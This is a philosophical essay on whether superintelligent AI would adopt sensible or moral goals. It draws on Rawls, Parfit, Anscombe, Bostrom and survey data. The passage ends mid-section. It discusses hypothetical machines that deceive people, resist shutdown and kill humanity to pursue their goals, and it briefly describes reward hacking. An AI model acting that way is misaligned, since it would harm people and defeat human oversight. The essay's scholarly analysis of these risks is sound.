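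If this argument succeeds, a paperclip maximiser that reflects is committed to valuing people, even if it doesn't realise it. However, the first step describes how people deliberate, and a machine that simply picks the plan with the most paperclips never has to consider whether it endorses paperclips. Critics have attacked the last step most. A thoroughly selfish person seems able to treat his own needs as reasons for him to act without treating other people's needs the same way.

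### A life spent counting grass

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, defines a person's good as whatever belongs to the plan of life that the person would choose with full information and careful thought. He gives an example close to the paperclip maximiser, a man whose only pleasure is counting the blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. The man is intelligent and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls says that his definition forces us to admit that counting grass is good for this man.

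Rawls would first look for another explanation, such as that the man acquired an aversion to human company early in life and counts grass to avoid people. He also thinks we can criticise ends in several ways. Trying to prove a mathematical statement known to be false is pointless, and anyone who discovers he is doing this will stop. A person may lose interest in a goal when she realises that it came from a childhood accident or a long period of deprivation. But if the man by nature enjoys only counting grass, and there is no feasible way to change this, his rational plan will centre on counting grass.

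The grass counter is an exception to what Rawls calls the Aristotelian Principle, which says that people enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more as the activity becomes more complex. Someone who can play both chess and draughts, for example, will generally prefer chess. Rawls presents the principle as a fact about human desires, probably a product of natural selection, and he uses the grass counter to show that his account of a person's good would still hold if the principle were false. The human preference for complexity may be why it seems obvious that a brilliant machine would tire of paperclips, but a machine that natural selection didn't produce may not share it.

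Even if Rawls's Aristotelian Principle applied to an AI that makes paperclips, the AI might not give them up. Rawls says the principle predicts only that people will move on to more complex versions of whatever they do, and that it doesn't favour any particular activity. A prisoner with nothing else to do, for example, may make his daily routine more elaborate. The AI could likewise move from bending wire to designing a factory that can take a planet apart.

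The example gives the paperclip maximiser only limited support. The grass counter enjoys what he does, and it is hard to say whether a machine would enjoy anything. His nature is also impossible to change, while engineers might easily change a machine's goal. And Rawls requires a rational plan to respect the principles of justice, so the man may count existing grass but not demolish a town to grow more.

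### Agony on a Tuesday

Parfit thought Rawls's kind of test was too permissive. Under what he calls the Deliberative Theory, people have most reason to do what would best achieve the things they would want if they knew the facts and were thinking clearly. He objects that someone might know the facts, think clearly and still prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. If this person had a doomsday machine, the theory would imply that using it was rational.

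A supporter of the theory could reply that nobody who was thinking clearly would have such a desire. Many people say the same about a superintelligence that wants to make paperclips. Parfit points out that this reply could be either a definition or a prediction. If "thinking clearly" excludes the desire by definition, the claim is trivial, and its supporter has already had to decide which desires are irrational. If it is a prediction, it is hard to know whether it is true.

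Parfit's own view is that some desires are irrational in themselves. His best-known example is a man who cares about the quality of all his future experiences except those that will happen on a Tuesday. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one who will suffer, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit concludes that the man is irrational, because the day on which the agony will happen is no reason to prefer it.

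Since nobody is like this, Parfit also describes a man whose attitude is closer to a common one. He cares fully about the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. He would rather have three weeks of pain in thirteen months' time than two weeks of pain in eleven:

Two weeks, eleven months away: 2 × 1 = 2

Three weeks, thirteen months away: 3 × 0.5 = 1.5

Another man gives generously to flood victims who live less than a mile from his home and ignores those who live a mile and a quarter away. Parfit says each man cares less about equal suffering because of when or where it happens, and draws the line at an arbitrary point.

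The paperclip maximiser values every paperclip equally, regardless of when or where it exists. A machine that ignored the paperclips it would have on future Tuesdays would be irrational in much the same way as Parfit's man, but correcting this would make it care about *more* paperclips. Parfit also says that having no concern for others is deplorable but may not be irrational, so the machine's indifference to people doesn't show that it is irrational.

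Parfit also holds, more generally, that it is irrational to desire something "in no respect worth desiring". This principle could apply here, but he interprets it leniently. The philosopher Thomas Nagel had imagined someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon just because he likes the idea. Parfit calls this an excellent whim, though he thought wanting parsley in the sea was a poor one. If wanting parsley on the moon is acceptable, wanting a paperclip there may be too. It is much harder to defend wanting so many paperclips that nothing else survives, but the objection is then mainly to the destruction of everything else.

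A stronger objection is that reason might require everyone to care about morality and about other people's needs. Parfit raises this possibility but deliberately leaves it open. If reason does require this, the machine would be irrational for not caring about these things, even if its interest in paperclips were harmless.

Sharon Street replied to Parfit in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She argues that the man looks irrational partly because we haven't imagined him in enough detail. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Richard Chappell, who disagrees with her, describes two versions of the man that she considers. In one, his attitude changes at midnight. On Monday he plots to make sure the operation goes ahead, and on Tuesday he tries to get out of it, almost as if a different person took over his body once a week. In the other, the man, whom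 Street calls Indy, remains indifferent all Tuesday. Perhaps because of some quirk of evolution, he regularly becomes detached from pain, like a Buddhist monk who can distance himself from the pain of hot coals. If pain doesn't trouble Indy on Tuesdays, it is sensible for him to have his operations then.

Chappell objects that Indy cares about suffering in the normal way and just doesn't suffer on Tuesdays. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because he had stopped minding pain. Chappell therefore offers him a choice between two experiences produced by a machine, intense suffering on a Tuesday or moderate suffering on a Wednesday. On the Tuesday, the machine would switch off his detachment, perhaps by making him believe it was Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is sane but not really indifferent to Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he no longer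 seems reasonable.

This is a good test because it distinguishes a strange constitution from a strange preference. But Chappell's conclusion that the strange preference is irrational relies on intuition, as he says himself. Someone who doesn't share that intuition can ask what standard the man has violated, if his wants are all consistent and he rejects Chappell's standard.

### Consistent and terrible

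Street answers that he hasn't violated any. She denies that any truths about what people have reason to do are independent of everyone's evaluative attitudes. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a Harvard course handout, explains that these attitudes include desires, approval and disapproval, and even an unreflective tendency to feel that one thing counts in favour of another. If the man's attitudes fit together perfectly, he has the reasons they give him, however odd. Street calls such people "ideally coherent eccentrics".

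Two of the eccentrics she discusses come from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. His coherent Caligula wants to make other people suffer, and however long he reflects, he finds no conflict among his values. Gibbard used him in a 1999 essay to question Korsgaard's argument, because Caligula can value his own power to choose and trample on everybody else's without contradicting himself. Gibbard's coherent anorexic would rather starve to death than have a fuller figure, even when she is calm and knows all the facts.

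Gibbard doesn't conclude that their choices are rational. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he argued that to call something rational is to express acceptance of norms that permit it. The anorexic accepts norms that require her to starve. Someone who rejects those norms can call her starving irrational, and can mean that it would be irrational whatever norms she accepted. Street would say that the woman does have reason to starve, given what she values, and that we find this hard to believe because we have never met anyone remotely like her.

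Street and Gibbard disagree about what to call the anorexic, but they agree that being consistent would not stop her from starving herself. The agreement matters more for predicting what a machine would do. If an agent can be perfectly consistent and still have a terrible goal, then making it think more carefully may make it more consistent without improving its goal.

Street's explanation of our intuitions is also relevant to machines. A real person who seemed to want only to count grass or hurt people would almost certainly have other desires that conflicted with this one, so we are usually right to suspect that something has gone wrong. She thinks that an eccentric with no such conflict would be more like a visitor from another planet. A paperclip maximiser would be at least as foreign to us as an alien, so it may have no conflicting desires either.

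### A saucer of mud

Elizabeth Anscombe makes the other complaint about bizarre goals in *Intention* (1957). A man says that he wants a saucer of mud, and that he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it. A listener who took him seriously would try to find out what he saw in it, such as whether it was a symbol or whether something about it delighted him. If the man answers that he needn't see anything in it, because philosophers have taught that people can want anything, Anscombe calls this "fair nonsense". Gosling, in *Desirability Characterisations*, explains her idea as the claim that we can keep asking people why they want something until they describe it in a way that shows it to be desirable, and after that there is no point in asking again.

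The complaint is not that the man has chosen badly. It is that we don't yet understand him as wanting mud at all.

Anscombe's standard is easy to meet. The answer doesn't have to be moral, and the person may be wrong about whether the thing has the quality that attracts him. She considers a man who fetches objects, keeps them near him and fights off anyone who tries to remove them. He may be an idiot, she says, but we can recognise that he wants to own things.

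A paperclip maximiser that guarded its paperclips would seem to qualify. But the machine in the usual story aims only for paperclips to exist, whoever owns them. It needn't find them beautiful or enjoy having a complete set, and it may have no better answer to Anscombe's question than the man who wants the mud.

It would then resemble a man whom the philosopher Warren Quinn imagines in *Putting Rationality in its Place* (1993). Whenever this man sees that a radio is off, he tries to turn it on, though he doesn't want to hear music, the news or anything else. Quinn was criticising the view that desires are dispositions to act and that they give people reasons for acting. If that were true, the man's disposition would give him some reason to turn on every radio he came across. Quinn thinks the man has no such reason, and that an action makes rational sense only if the agent sees something good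 in it.

If Quinn is right, the paperclip maximiser has no reason to make even one paperclip. This criticism is more damaging than Parfit's because it applies even to a machine that makes a few paperclips and harms nobody. It seems persuasive as an account of what justifies action, since most people would think the man who turns on radios was unwell rather than successful.

But the man does turn on the radios, and a machine in a similar state would make the paperclips. Bostrom allows that a highly intelligent system might be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, and he suggests the more neutral term "optimization process". Someone who accepts Anscombe's view can say that such a system doesn't want paperclips, but then needs another word for what it is doing when it makes them.

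The complaint would help us predict the machine's behaviour only if the machine had to see something good in paperclips to keep making them. People may be a little like this. A woman who noticed that she was turning on radios for no reason would probably be alarmed and try to stop. But she would be alarmed because she cares about other things, such as her time and her sanity. Being good at planning doesn't seem to require an agent to see its goal as good.

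### Irrational and still intelligent

Bostrom formulated the orthogonality thesis as a claim about intelligence, and avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for something more demanding. He takes no position on whether Parfit is right that the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays is irrational. The man could still be superb at prediction, planning and finding means to his ends. For example, he could compare surgeons' schedules across the country and move all his painful appointments to Tuesdays. In Bostrom's terms, he would be highly intelligent even if he failed to respond to some "objective reason" that would move a fully rational agent.

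This answer protects the orthogonality thesis from nearly everything Kant, Korsgaard, Parfit and Quinn say about reason. Even if all four are right about what rationality requires, a machine could still plan brilliantly without meeting those requirements. The thinner notion also suits Bostrom's purpose of predicting what such machines would do.

However, someone who relies on this answer can no longer claim that a paperclip maximiser would be perfectly rational, or that there is no rational objection to its goal. Bostrom is careful about this, but people who defend his thesis by quoting Hume on the scratched finger make a stronger claim than they need, and many philosophers reject it.

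Bostrom also has to assume that an agent can plan well without the sensitivity to reasons that Parfit has in mind. The man who ignores future Tuesdays is weak evidence for this, because he is imaginary and Parfit stipulates that he knows all the facts. He is also normal in every other respect, and goes to some trouble to avoid pain on Wednesdays. At most he shows that a good planner could have one odd gap in his concerns, whereas the paperclip maximiser cares about nothing that we care about. A critic might add that the same ability lets us see that evidence is a reason to believe something and that agony is a reason to avoid something. If so, a machine couldn't be a brilliant scientist and fail to see that pain is bad. The Tuesday example doesn't settle whether the critic is right or whether, as Bostrom can reply, these are separate abilities and an agent might have one without the other.

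The problem is harder to avoid with a superintelligence, because it would by definition be much better than humans in domains that arguably include judging what is worth wanting. A machine better at this than Parfit would know every argument against its goal, including some that nobody has thought of yet. Bostrom would then have to say, as Dung does, that the machine could understand those arguments without being moved by them.

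The Tuesday man could be in the same position. He could read *Reasons and Persons*, find no fault in its argument, admit that he has no reason to prefer agony on a Tuesday, and book the operation for Tuesday anyway. Some philosophers would say he can't have meant what he admitted.

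## Would a very intelligent agent discover moral truths and act on them?

Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be morally required has at least some motivation to do it. If this is right, and if there are moral truths that a machine could discover, a superintelligence might be unable to keep making paperclips. It would work out that killing people is wrong, and that judgement would give it a motive to stop.

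### From moral truth to moral action

The argument has five premises:

1. There are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants (moral realism).
2. Intelligent agents can find out what these truths are.
3. A superintelligence would find them out.
4. Whoever judges that morality requires an act has a motive to do it.
5. This motive would outweigh the agent's other motives.

If all five are true, a superintelligence would do what morality requires. *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of Bostrom's thesis, calls the general idea the "motivating belief objection". If some true beliefs motivate everyone who holds them, and more intelligent beings hold more true beliefs, then a superintelligence must have certain goals and can't have certain others.

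In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers contrasts Kantian and Humean views of reason. On the Kantian view, more rational agents are also more moral, so a superintelligence might be exceptionally moral, whereas on the Humean view it could value almost anything. The five premises offer another way to reach the Kantian result, through facts that the agent discovers.

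Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examined moral realism as one of four possible weaknesses in the usual theory of what a superintelligence would want. In his reply to Müller and Cannon, he uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the combination of views needed to argue that a very intelligent agent would discover moral truths and act on them. He admits that if this combination holds, most of his case for expecting a paperclip maximiser to keep its goal fails. But he is sceptical, and remarks on how benign a universe would be if it had definite facts about good and bad, and laws of nature guaranteeing that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter will strive for the good.

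### Finding the truths

People who reject moral realism can be just as sure as anyone else that cruelty is wrong. Häggström cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who observes that "it is true that it is raining" tells us no more than "it is raining". Blackburn is as certain as realists are that you mustn't stomp on babies, but he thinks they often do little more than thump the table when they insist that this is *true*. If he is right about realism, a machine that doesn't already share our attitudes could discover facts about those attitudes, but no independent moral facts.

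Suppose there are moral truths. Some people who expect a machine to find them compare ethics with mathematics. People know a great deal about prime numbers without being able to see or touch them, and a machine able to take over the world would know more. If reasoning can discover truths about numbers, perhaps it can also discover truths about right and wrong.

Mistakes in ethics may never show up, which makes the comparison with mathematics less encouraging. Mathematical mistakes tend to show up, for example when a faulty proof leads to a contradiction or a bridge collapses. Gibbard's coherent Caligula, however, wants others to suffer and never contradicts himself or finds that his plans fail because of his values. Similarly, bad ethics might not reduce a paperclip maximiser's output the way bad arithmetic would.

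Evolutionary debunking arguments raise a further doubt about moral knowledge. According to these arguments, natural selection gave our ancestors moral attitudes that helped them survive and reproduce, whether or not those attitudes were true, so any match with the moral truth would seem to be a coincidence. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that such arguments make the problem of giving AI the right values harder both to state and to solve. A machine that learned ethics from human writing could also learn our moral mistakes.

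A realist can reply that evolution also gave people a general ability to reason, which they have used to prove theorems of no use to their ancestors and to criticise their own feelings of disgust. A superintelligence might reason much better. But an agent has to start from beliefs it already holds when it criticises its moral views. Reasoning can remove the contradictions from those views, but two agents that start with very different moral beliefs may both become consistent and still disagree.

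Even if moral truths can be discovered, a superintelligence might not come to believe them. Bostrom points out that the orthogonality thesis could still be true if some beliefs motivate everyone who holds them, provided that an agent can be extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. A paperclip maximiser that deceived people would have to know what they think is right, but not whether they are correct, just as an anthropologist can learn what a religion forbids without deciding whether its gods exist. A superintelligence could presumably investigate whether people's moral beliefs are correct, but the answer might not help it achieve its goals.

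Bostrom also suggests that an agent might lack a faculty it needs to fully understand moral facts. Perhaps nobody can fully grasp why agony is bad without having felt pain. If so, a machine that couldn't feel anything might predict what people in pain would say and do, and plan accordingly, without fully understanding why their pain is bad. Whether a machine without feelings could outwit humanity is an open question. The argument that a very intelligent agent would discover moral truths and act on them works only if such a machine couldn't, or if moral knowledge is possible without feelings.

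### The amoralist

Almost everyone agrees that moral judgements usually influence people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), they typically motivate us "at least to some degree", although we don't always do what we think we ought to do. Internalists go further and claim that there is an internal or necessary connection between moral judgement and motivation (Eggers, *Unconditional motivational internalism and Hume’s lesson*, 2015). Externalists deny that the connection is necessary. They can say that most people do what they think is right because they also want to be good, and that someone without this desire could make the same judgements and remain indifferent.

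Dung distinguishes two kinds of internalism. Strong internalism holds that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it. Conditional internalism holds this only for people who meet some further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. A severely depressed woman may judge that she ought to visit her mother and feel no inclination to go. Her case is a problem for strong internalism, but not for a conditional internalism that requires psychological normality.

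Conditional internalism does little to predict what a superintelligence would do, because the machine may not meet the condition. It is not psychologically normal by human standards, and it may not be practically rational if that requires more than skill at finding means to ends. The argument therefore needs strong internalism, which Dung grants for the sake of argument.

The standard objection to strong internalism is the amoralist, a person who understands morality very well but doesn't care about it. She might be a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics and gives her friends wise advice, yet feels no motivation to do what she says people ought to do. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that she is making moral judgements. They think that when she says she ought to keep a promise, she may mean only that other people would call it her duty,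 or she may not fully grasp what "ought" means.

Dung argues that this defence of internalism leaves it unable to reassure us. Internalism, as he understands it, is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and it doesn't predict how an intelligent machine will behave. Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone without hesitating. Strong internalism implies that the statement was not a sincere moral judgement, but it doesn't imply that the killing could not happen.

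Dung's reply shows that the argument uses "judge" in two senses. In the thin sense, an agent judges that morality requires an act if it can work out that this is so and explain why. In the thick sense, it must also have some motivation to do the act. A superintelligence would plausibly make correct moral judgements in the thin sense, since this is a matter of ability. But strong internalism is about judgements in the thick sense. To infer that the machine would make those too, we would have to know that its conclusions about morality would motivate it, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

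An internalist might object that no one could become extremely good at ethics without caring about it. That may be true, but it is a claim about how minds learn, which the definition of a moral judgement can't establish. It is also hard to reconcile with the strong internalists' own account of the amoralist, who writes excellent papers on ethics without caring about it.

Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could have nothing like human beliefs or desires. It would then be unclear whether the machine made moral judgements at all, so we could conclude even less from internalism.

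### Would the moral motive win?

An agent that is motivated by its moral beliefs may still not act on them. A man can believe that he ought to give more to charity, feel a slight pull to do so, and buy a new car instead. Bostrom notes that even if beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might pursue any goal if it had other desires of "sufficient, overriding strength".

Defenders of the argument can reply that people fail to do what they think is right because of weakness of will, which a fully rational machine wouldn't have. But weakness of will means failing to do what one judges best overall. A machine without it might still judge that morality requires it to spare us, decide that it would rather have the paperclips, all things considered, and act on that decision.

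They can also point out that people overcome strong desires by thinking about them. Someone may conclude that his disgust at a harmless practice is no reason to ban it, although the disgust is part of his nature. A machine that recognised something as more worthwhile than paperclips might likewise overcome its desire for them. This is possible, but the man overrules his disgust with the help of other concerns, such as fairness, which the machine may lack.

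A weak moral motive could still make a great difference once the machine was secure. If it controlled many galaxies, it would give up almost nothing by leaving the Earth alone, so even a slight preference for sparing people might be enough. The dangerous period would come earlier, when people could still switch the machine off and it might lose everything by sparing them.

### How many philosophers accept the premises?

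Moral realism and internalism are both respectable views. Dung reports that in a 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 65.35% of metaethicists (philosophers who study the nature of morality) accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Only 41.18% accepted or leaned towards internalism, slightly fewer than the 44.80% who favoured externalism.

The argument needs both views to be true. If metaethicists' answers to the two questions were independent, the share holding both would be:

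0.6535 × 0.4118 ≈ 0.27, or about 27%

Dung expects realists to be more likely than other philosophers to be externalists, which would make the share smaller. Realists may lean this way because, if moral truths are facts like any others, it seems that someone could learn one and not care about it. People who think that moral judgements express feelings or commitments can more easily explain why these judgements motivate, but most of them are not realists. The reasons for accepting one premise can therefore be reasons for doubting the other.

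The figures for metaethicists alone put the share between about 7% and 41%. The survey's published correlations suggest that it is not very far from 27%. PhilPapers' *Moral motivation*, which covers all the philosophers surveyed, reports no correlation stronger than 0.22 between internalism and an answer to any other main question. If the correlation between realism and internalism among metaethicists were −0.22, the share would fall to about 22%. This is a rough estimate because metaethicists may differ from other philosophers.

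Philosophers in general gave similar answers. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62.07% favour moral realism and 26.12% reject it in favour of anti-realism, while 41.01% favour internalism and 39.33% externalism. Opinion about internalism has shifted slightly. In departments comparable to those in a 2009 survey, support for it fell from 34.91% to 29.63%, and support for externalism rose from 29.75% to 33.18%. (These percentages are lower because they include people who skipped the question or didn't know enough to answer.)

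Even 22% would overstate support for the argument. The survey didn't distinguish strong from conditional internalism, and many internalists hold only the conditional view. Nor did it ask whether a moral motive would outweigh every other motive. Its finding that 69.25% of philosophers favour "cognitivism" doesn't support the premise that intelligent agents can discover moral truths. Philosophers normally use the word for the view that moral judgements express beliefs, whereas Häggström uses it for the view that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the true morality.

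A contributor to *implications of moral realism on ai safety*, a LessWrong discussion, takes the realist majority as evidence of problems in philosophy rather than as evidence for realism. That seems too dismissive, but specialists have debated realism for decades without agreement, so it is not a premise to rely on when designing a machine.

Someone who finds each of the five premises quite likely should still hesitate to accept all five together. If she gives each one a probability of 80%, supposing that the earlier ones are true, the probability that they are all true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Häggström concludes that the possibility of the Tall Order lowers the risk from superintelligence without removing it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if at least one premise is false and zero if they are all true. The overall risk is then 0.67 × 10%, or about 6.7%.

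### A goal that the machine has to work out

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) looks for a moral motive inside the paperclip maximiser's own goal, without relying on moral truths or strong internalism. He starts by observing that even "maximise paperclips" is vague. It leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a computer simulation, and whether something counts as a paperclip if nobody is left to clip paper with it. Designers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine will have to work out its final goal for itself.

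Petersen uses the name "Hume's dilemma" for a difficulty that Häggström also raised. If a machine judges its final goals by some standard, that standard seems to be its real final goal, and if it has no standard, any change is arbitrary. Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence, meaning how well the machine's beliefs and possible goals fit together. He thinks coherence can guide the machine without being a goal itself. Suppose Scrooge comes to prefer good company to money. Even if we say that he always wanted happiness and has found a better means to it, "happiness" is so vague that working out what it involves is hardly different from choosing new ends.

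Coherence alone doesn't make an agent moral, as Petersen accepts in view of Gibbard's Caligula. He therefore adds some beliefs that he expects any superintelligence to have:

- Software can be copied, split and merged, so there is no sharp line between the machine's future self and a separate machine that inherits its goals.
- To act coherently over time, the machine has to take account of all these successors.
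- The machine is itself a successor of its human designers, so their goals help to determine its own. It can see that they wanted paperclips to be useful.
- There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and those of other people, so the machine has to find a coherent way to fit everyone's goals together.

Petersen says that fitting everyone's goals together in this way plausibly *is* ethical reasoning. Even if the designer were a mad scientist who wanted revenge on her old boss, the machine would consider other people's goals as well as hers.

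This is an ingenious argument, and its first part is persuasive. A machine with a vague goal does have to settle what the goal means, and facts about the world can affect the answer. Petersen compares the process with a design that Bostrom considers, in which a machine weighs up several possible goals according to how likely each is to be the right one. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that only paperclips count and a 30% chance that staples count too. It can make 100 paperclips, or 60 paperclips and 200 staples:

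Paperclips only: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 100 = 100

Paperclips and staples: 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 260 = 120

The agent makes both paperclips and staples. Then it reads its designers' emails, finds no mention of staples, and becomes 95% sure that only paperclips count. Making both is now worth 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 260 = 70, so it makes only paperclips.

The emails matter because the machine treats its designers' wishes as evidence of what its goal should be. In Bostrom's design, this depends on a "value criterion", a rule for what makes a goal the right one. Petersen admits it is a mystery how designers could specify a detailed criterion they largely control. With a different criterion, the machine could read the same emails and ignore them. It might settle the question about staples by choosing whichever interpretation was easiest to satisfy.

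The argument from successors to predecessors is even weaker. A paperclip maximiser cares about its successors because they will make paperclips. It has no concern for their welfare, or even its own, to extend to others. If it noticed that humans were similar to its copies, it might conclude that it could put humans to work making paperclips too. A woman who is unsure what to do with her life may learn something from her grandparents' ambitions, but she can reject them without being incoherent.

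Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30%, which he says is lower than he would have put it before reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He also concedes that if designers could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, the machine might have nothing to work out, and humanity would "still be in serious trouble".

### Morality might not favour humans

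A superintelligence that followed the true morality would be safe for humanity only if that morality protected us. According to hedonistic utilitarianism, the right act is whichever produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, no matter who feels it. Häggström describes Bostrom's discussion of what a superintelligence might do if this theory were true. It would have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Since human brains are surely not that arrangement, it would kill us all.

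Müller and Cannon accept that the true morality might call for human extinction, but say that this would undermine the spirit of calling extinction a "risk". In a footnote, Dung says that if extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. That may be right, but few people who hope that a superintelligence will discover ethics are hoping for this outcome. The possibility also means that the 6.7% calculated above underestimates the risk of extinction, because the calculation left out the chance that a moral machine would kill everyone.

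Nobody knows how likely this outcome is. PhilPapers found that none of the main kinds of moral theory had majority support among philosophers. Virtue ethics was favoured by 36.99%, deontology, which emphasises duties and rights, by 32.05%, and consequentialism, the family of theories that includes hedonistic utilitarianism, by 30.56%. If a machine accepted a deontological theory, that theory might forbid it to kill people, however much pleasure it could create by doing so.

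Bostrom suggested a compromise, quoted by Häggström, in which humanity would let almost the whole accessible universe become hedonium and keep only the Milky Way. With a hundred billion other galaxies available, this would sacrifice roughly a billionth of one per cent of the possible pleasure. But people could choose this compromise only if they could decide the machine's values, because a machine compelled to obey hedonistic utilitarianism would try to convert the Milky Way as well.

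## Do intelligent people pursue sensible goals?

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, but people can observe one another, and some very intelligent people devote themselves to things that look pointless or ruinous. Those who doubt that intelligence brings good goals often argue as follows:

1. Humans are general intelligences.
2. Some humans pursue absurd or self-destructive goals.
3. Therefore, general intelligence does not guarantee sensible goals.

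The argument is valid, and one clear case would establish its second premise. The first premise is hard to deny, since human abilities set the standard for general intelligence. Even someone who thinks general intelligence includes the ability to judge one's own goals has to accept that humans have this ability and that some use it badly or not at all.

Intelligent people might still tend to have sensible goals, even though intelligence doesn't guarantee them. If 99 in 100 did, it would be reasonable to expect sensible goals from the next one you met. Intelligence might also guarantee sensible goals above some level that no human has reached. Similarly, hardly any three-year-olds can read a clock, but children learn to as they become cleverer. So the argument refutes the claim that a machine with human abilities must have sensible goals, but not the same claim about a superintelligence.

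### Lapses, bad means and strange goals

In many of the usual examples of clever people behaving foolishly, the person has sensible final goals but acts against them. A gambler who has sworn to stop and loses the rent again on Friday still wants to keep his home, so he is failing by his own standards. Keith Stanovich's view that rationality is separate from intelligence allows for clever people who run their own lives badly. Such cases show that intelligence doesn't guarantee self-control, but not that an intelligent agent could calmly want something worthless.

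The same may be true of the heroin addict, whom Häggström considers perhaps the closest human equivalent of a paperclip maximiser. If the addict desperately wants to be free of his craving, he is much less single-minded than the machine, which has no desire to change its goal.

Other people choose bad means to ordinary goals. A woman who spends her savings on a worthless cancer cure wants to live. She would keep her money if she knew the cure didn't work, so greater intelligence or better information might well help her.

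The relevant examples are people who still hold a strange goal after reflecting on it. A man might collect beer mats for forty years, know that most people find this ridiculous, and conclude after thinking about it that he would do the same again. A hermit might fast, sleep on bare stone and have no regrets. Both men are in control of themselves, and they need not be wrong about any ordinary fact.

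Even these cases are less clear than they look. The collector may enjoy the search and the company of other collectors, both ordinary things to want. The hermit may fast because he believes it brings him closer to God, in which case fasting is a means, and a good one only if he is right. Both men probably care about other things too, and would stop to pull a child out of a river. So real people provide good evidence that a general intelligence can have an odd goal among many normal ones, but the evidence that it could have only an odd goal comes mainly from philosophers' imagined examples.

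### Contraception

Natural selection shaped human desires by favouring those that led people to leave more descendants. Many people know this and still use contraception, because they don't want as many descendants as possible. Learning how their desires arose doesn't make them want that many.

This example involves millions of informed and thoughtful people, so nobody can dismiss them as eccentrics. It counts against the idea that a machine would adopt its designers' aim as soon as it understood that aim. But designers, unlike natural selection, have wishes that a machine might care about.

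People use contraception to finish their studies, to avoid poverty or to have more time for the children they already have, so it isn't an example of an absurd goal. It shows that an agent can understand the process that produced its goals and still pursue something else, which may be sensible.

Dung mentions a related argument in a footnote. Some AI systems "reward hack", meaning they score well on the measure used in training without doing what it was meant to capture. One could argue that humans and animals do this too, and that the orthogonality thesis therefore roughly describes parts of their psychology. Sex with contraception seems to be an example, since people get the pleasure without having children.

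### The Nuremberg defendants

A goal can also be terrible without being absurd, and terrible goals are closer to what people fear from machines. At the Nuremberg trial of leading Nazis, 21 of the defendants took a German adaptation of the Wechsler-Bellevue, then one of the most widely used intelligence tests. Their average score was 128, according to The Vintage News (2016). This was classified as "very superior" on the test, and only about 2.2% of the population scored that high.

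History Room (2021) lists scores from 106, for the newspaper publisher Julius Streicher, to 143, for the banker Hjalmar Schacht. Hermann Göring, who commanded the air force, scored 138, and Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who governed the occupied Netherlands, scored 141. The court sentenced both to death. It acquitted Schacht, who had the highest score, and two others.

These scores show that a person can be far more intelligent than average and still serve a murderous cause. We can't infer from them whether intelligence makes cruelty more or less likely, because the prosecutors chose the defendants for their high positions, and reaching such a position in any government probably takes some ability.

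Insanity is not a general explanation. The International Military Tribunal's *Report of Examination of Defendant Streicher* (1945) records that the psychiatrists who examined him unanimously concluded that he was sane. However, he was only one of the 21 defendants, and he had the lowest score.

A better objection is that the defendants may have had ordinary goals and false beliefs. A man who sincerely believed he was defending his country against a racial conspiracy had a familiar goal, though he pursued it by monstrous means, and a wiser man would have seen that there was no conspiracy. This may be true of some of the defendants. But a man could evidently score 138 and still hold such beliefs, and people often believe what suits their ambitions or hatreds.

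Not all of them lacked moral understanding. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the navy, also scored 138. Famous Trials quotes him complaining in May 1946 that politicians had brought about "these disgusting crimes" and that he had to share the blame. The prosecution's case against him included an order that forbade submarine crews to rescue survivors from the ships they sank. A defendant has a strong reason to condemn crimes in public, so his words are weak evidence of what he felt, but they show that he knew what other people would condemn.

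### Psychopathy

Researchers have to compare large numbers of people to find out whether intelligent people tend to have better values. Some of the most useful studies concern psychopathy, a group of personality traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse, deceitfulness and impulsiveness. A callous person may understand other people well without caring about them, as a dangerous machine might. If intelligence made people care about others, intelligent people should be much less callous.

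Popular fiction suggests the reverse, with brilliant killers such as Hannibal Lecter. In 1941, Hervey Cleckley also credited psychopaths with "good intelligence" in one of the earliest clinical descriptions of them.

Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, combined 94 studies of 46,784 people, most of them in the United States. Across 105 results, the correlation between intelligence and psychopathy was −0.07, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. More intelligent people were therefore very slightly less psychopathic on average.

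If both traits follow the usual bell curve, a simple formula shows how little this means:

p = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Here *p* is the share of people with above-average intelligence who also have an above-average level of the other trait, and the arcsine is in radians. For r = −0.07, p = 0.5 − 0.022, or about 48%. The table applies the formula to some of the results from Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues.

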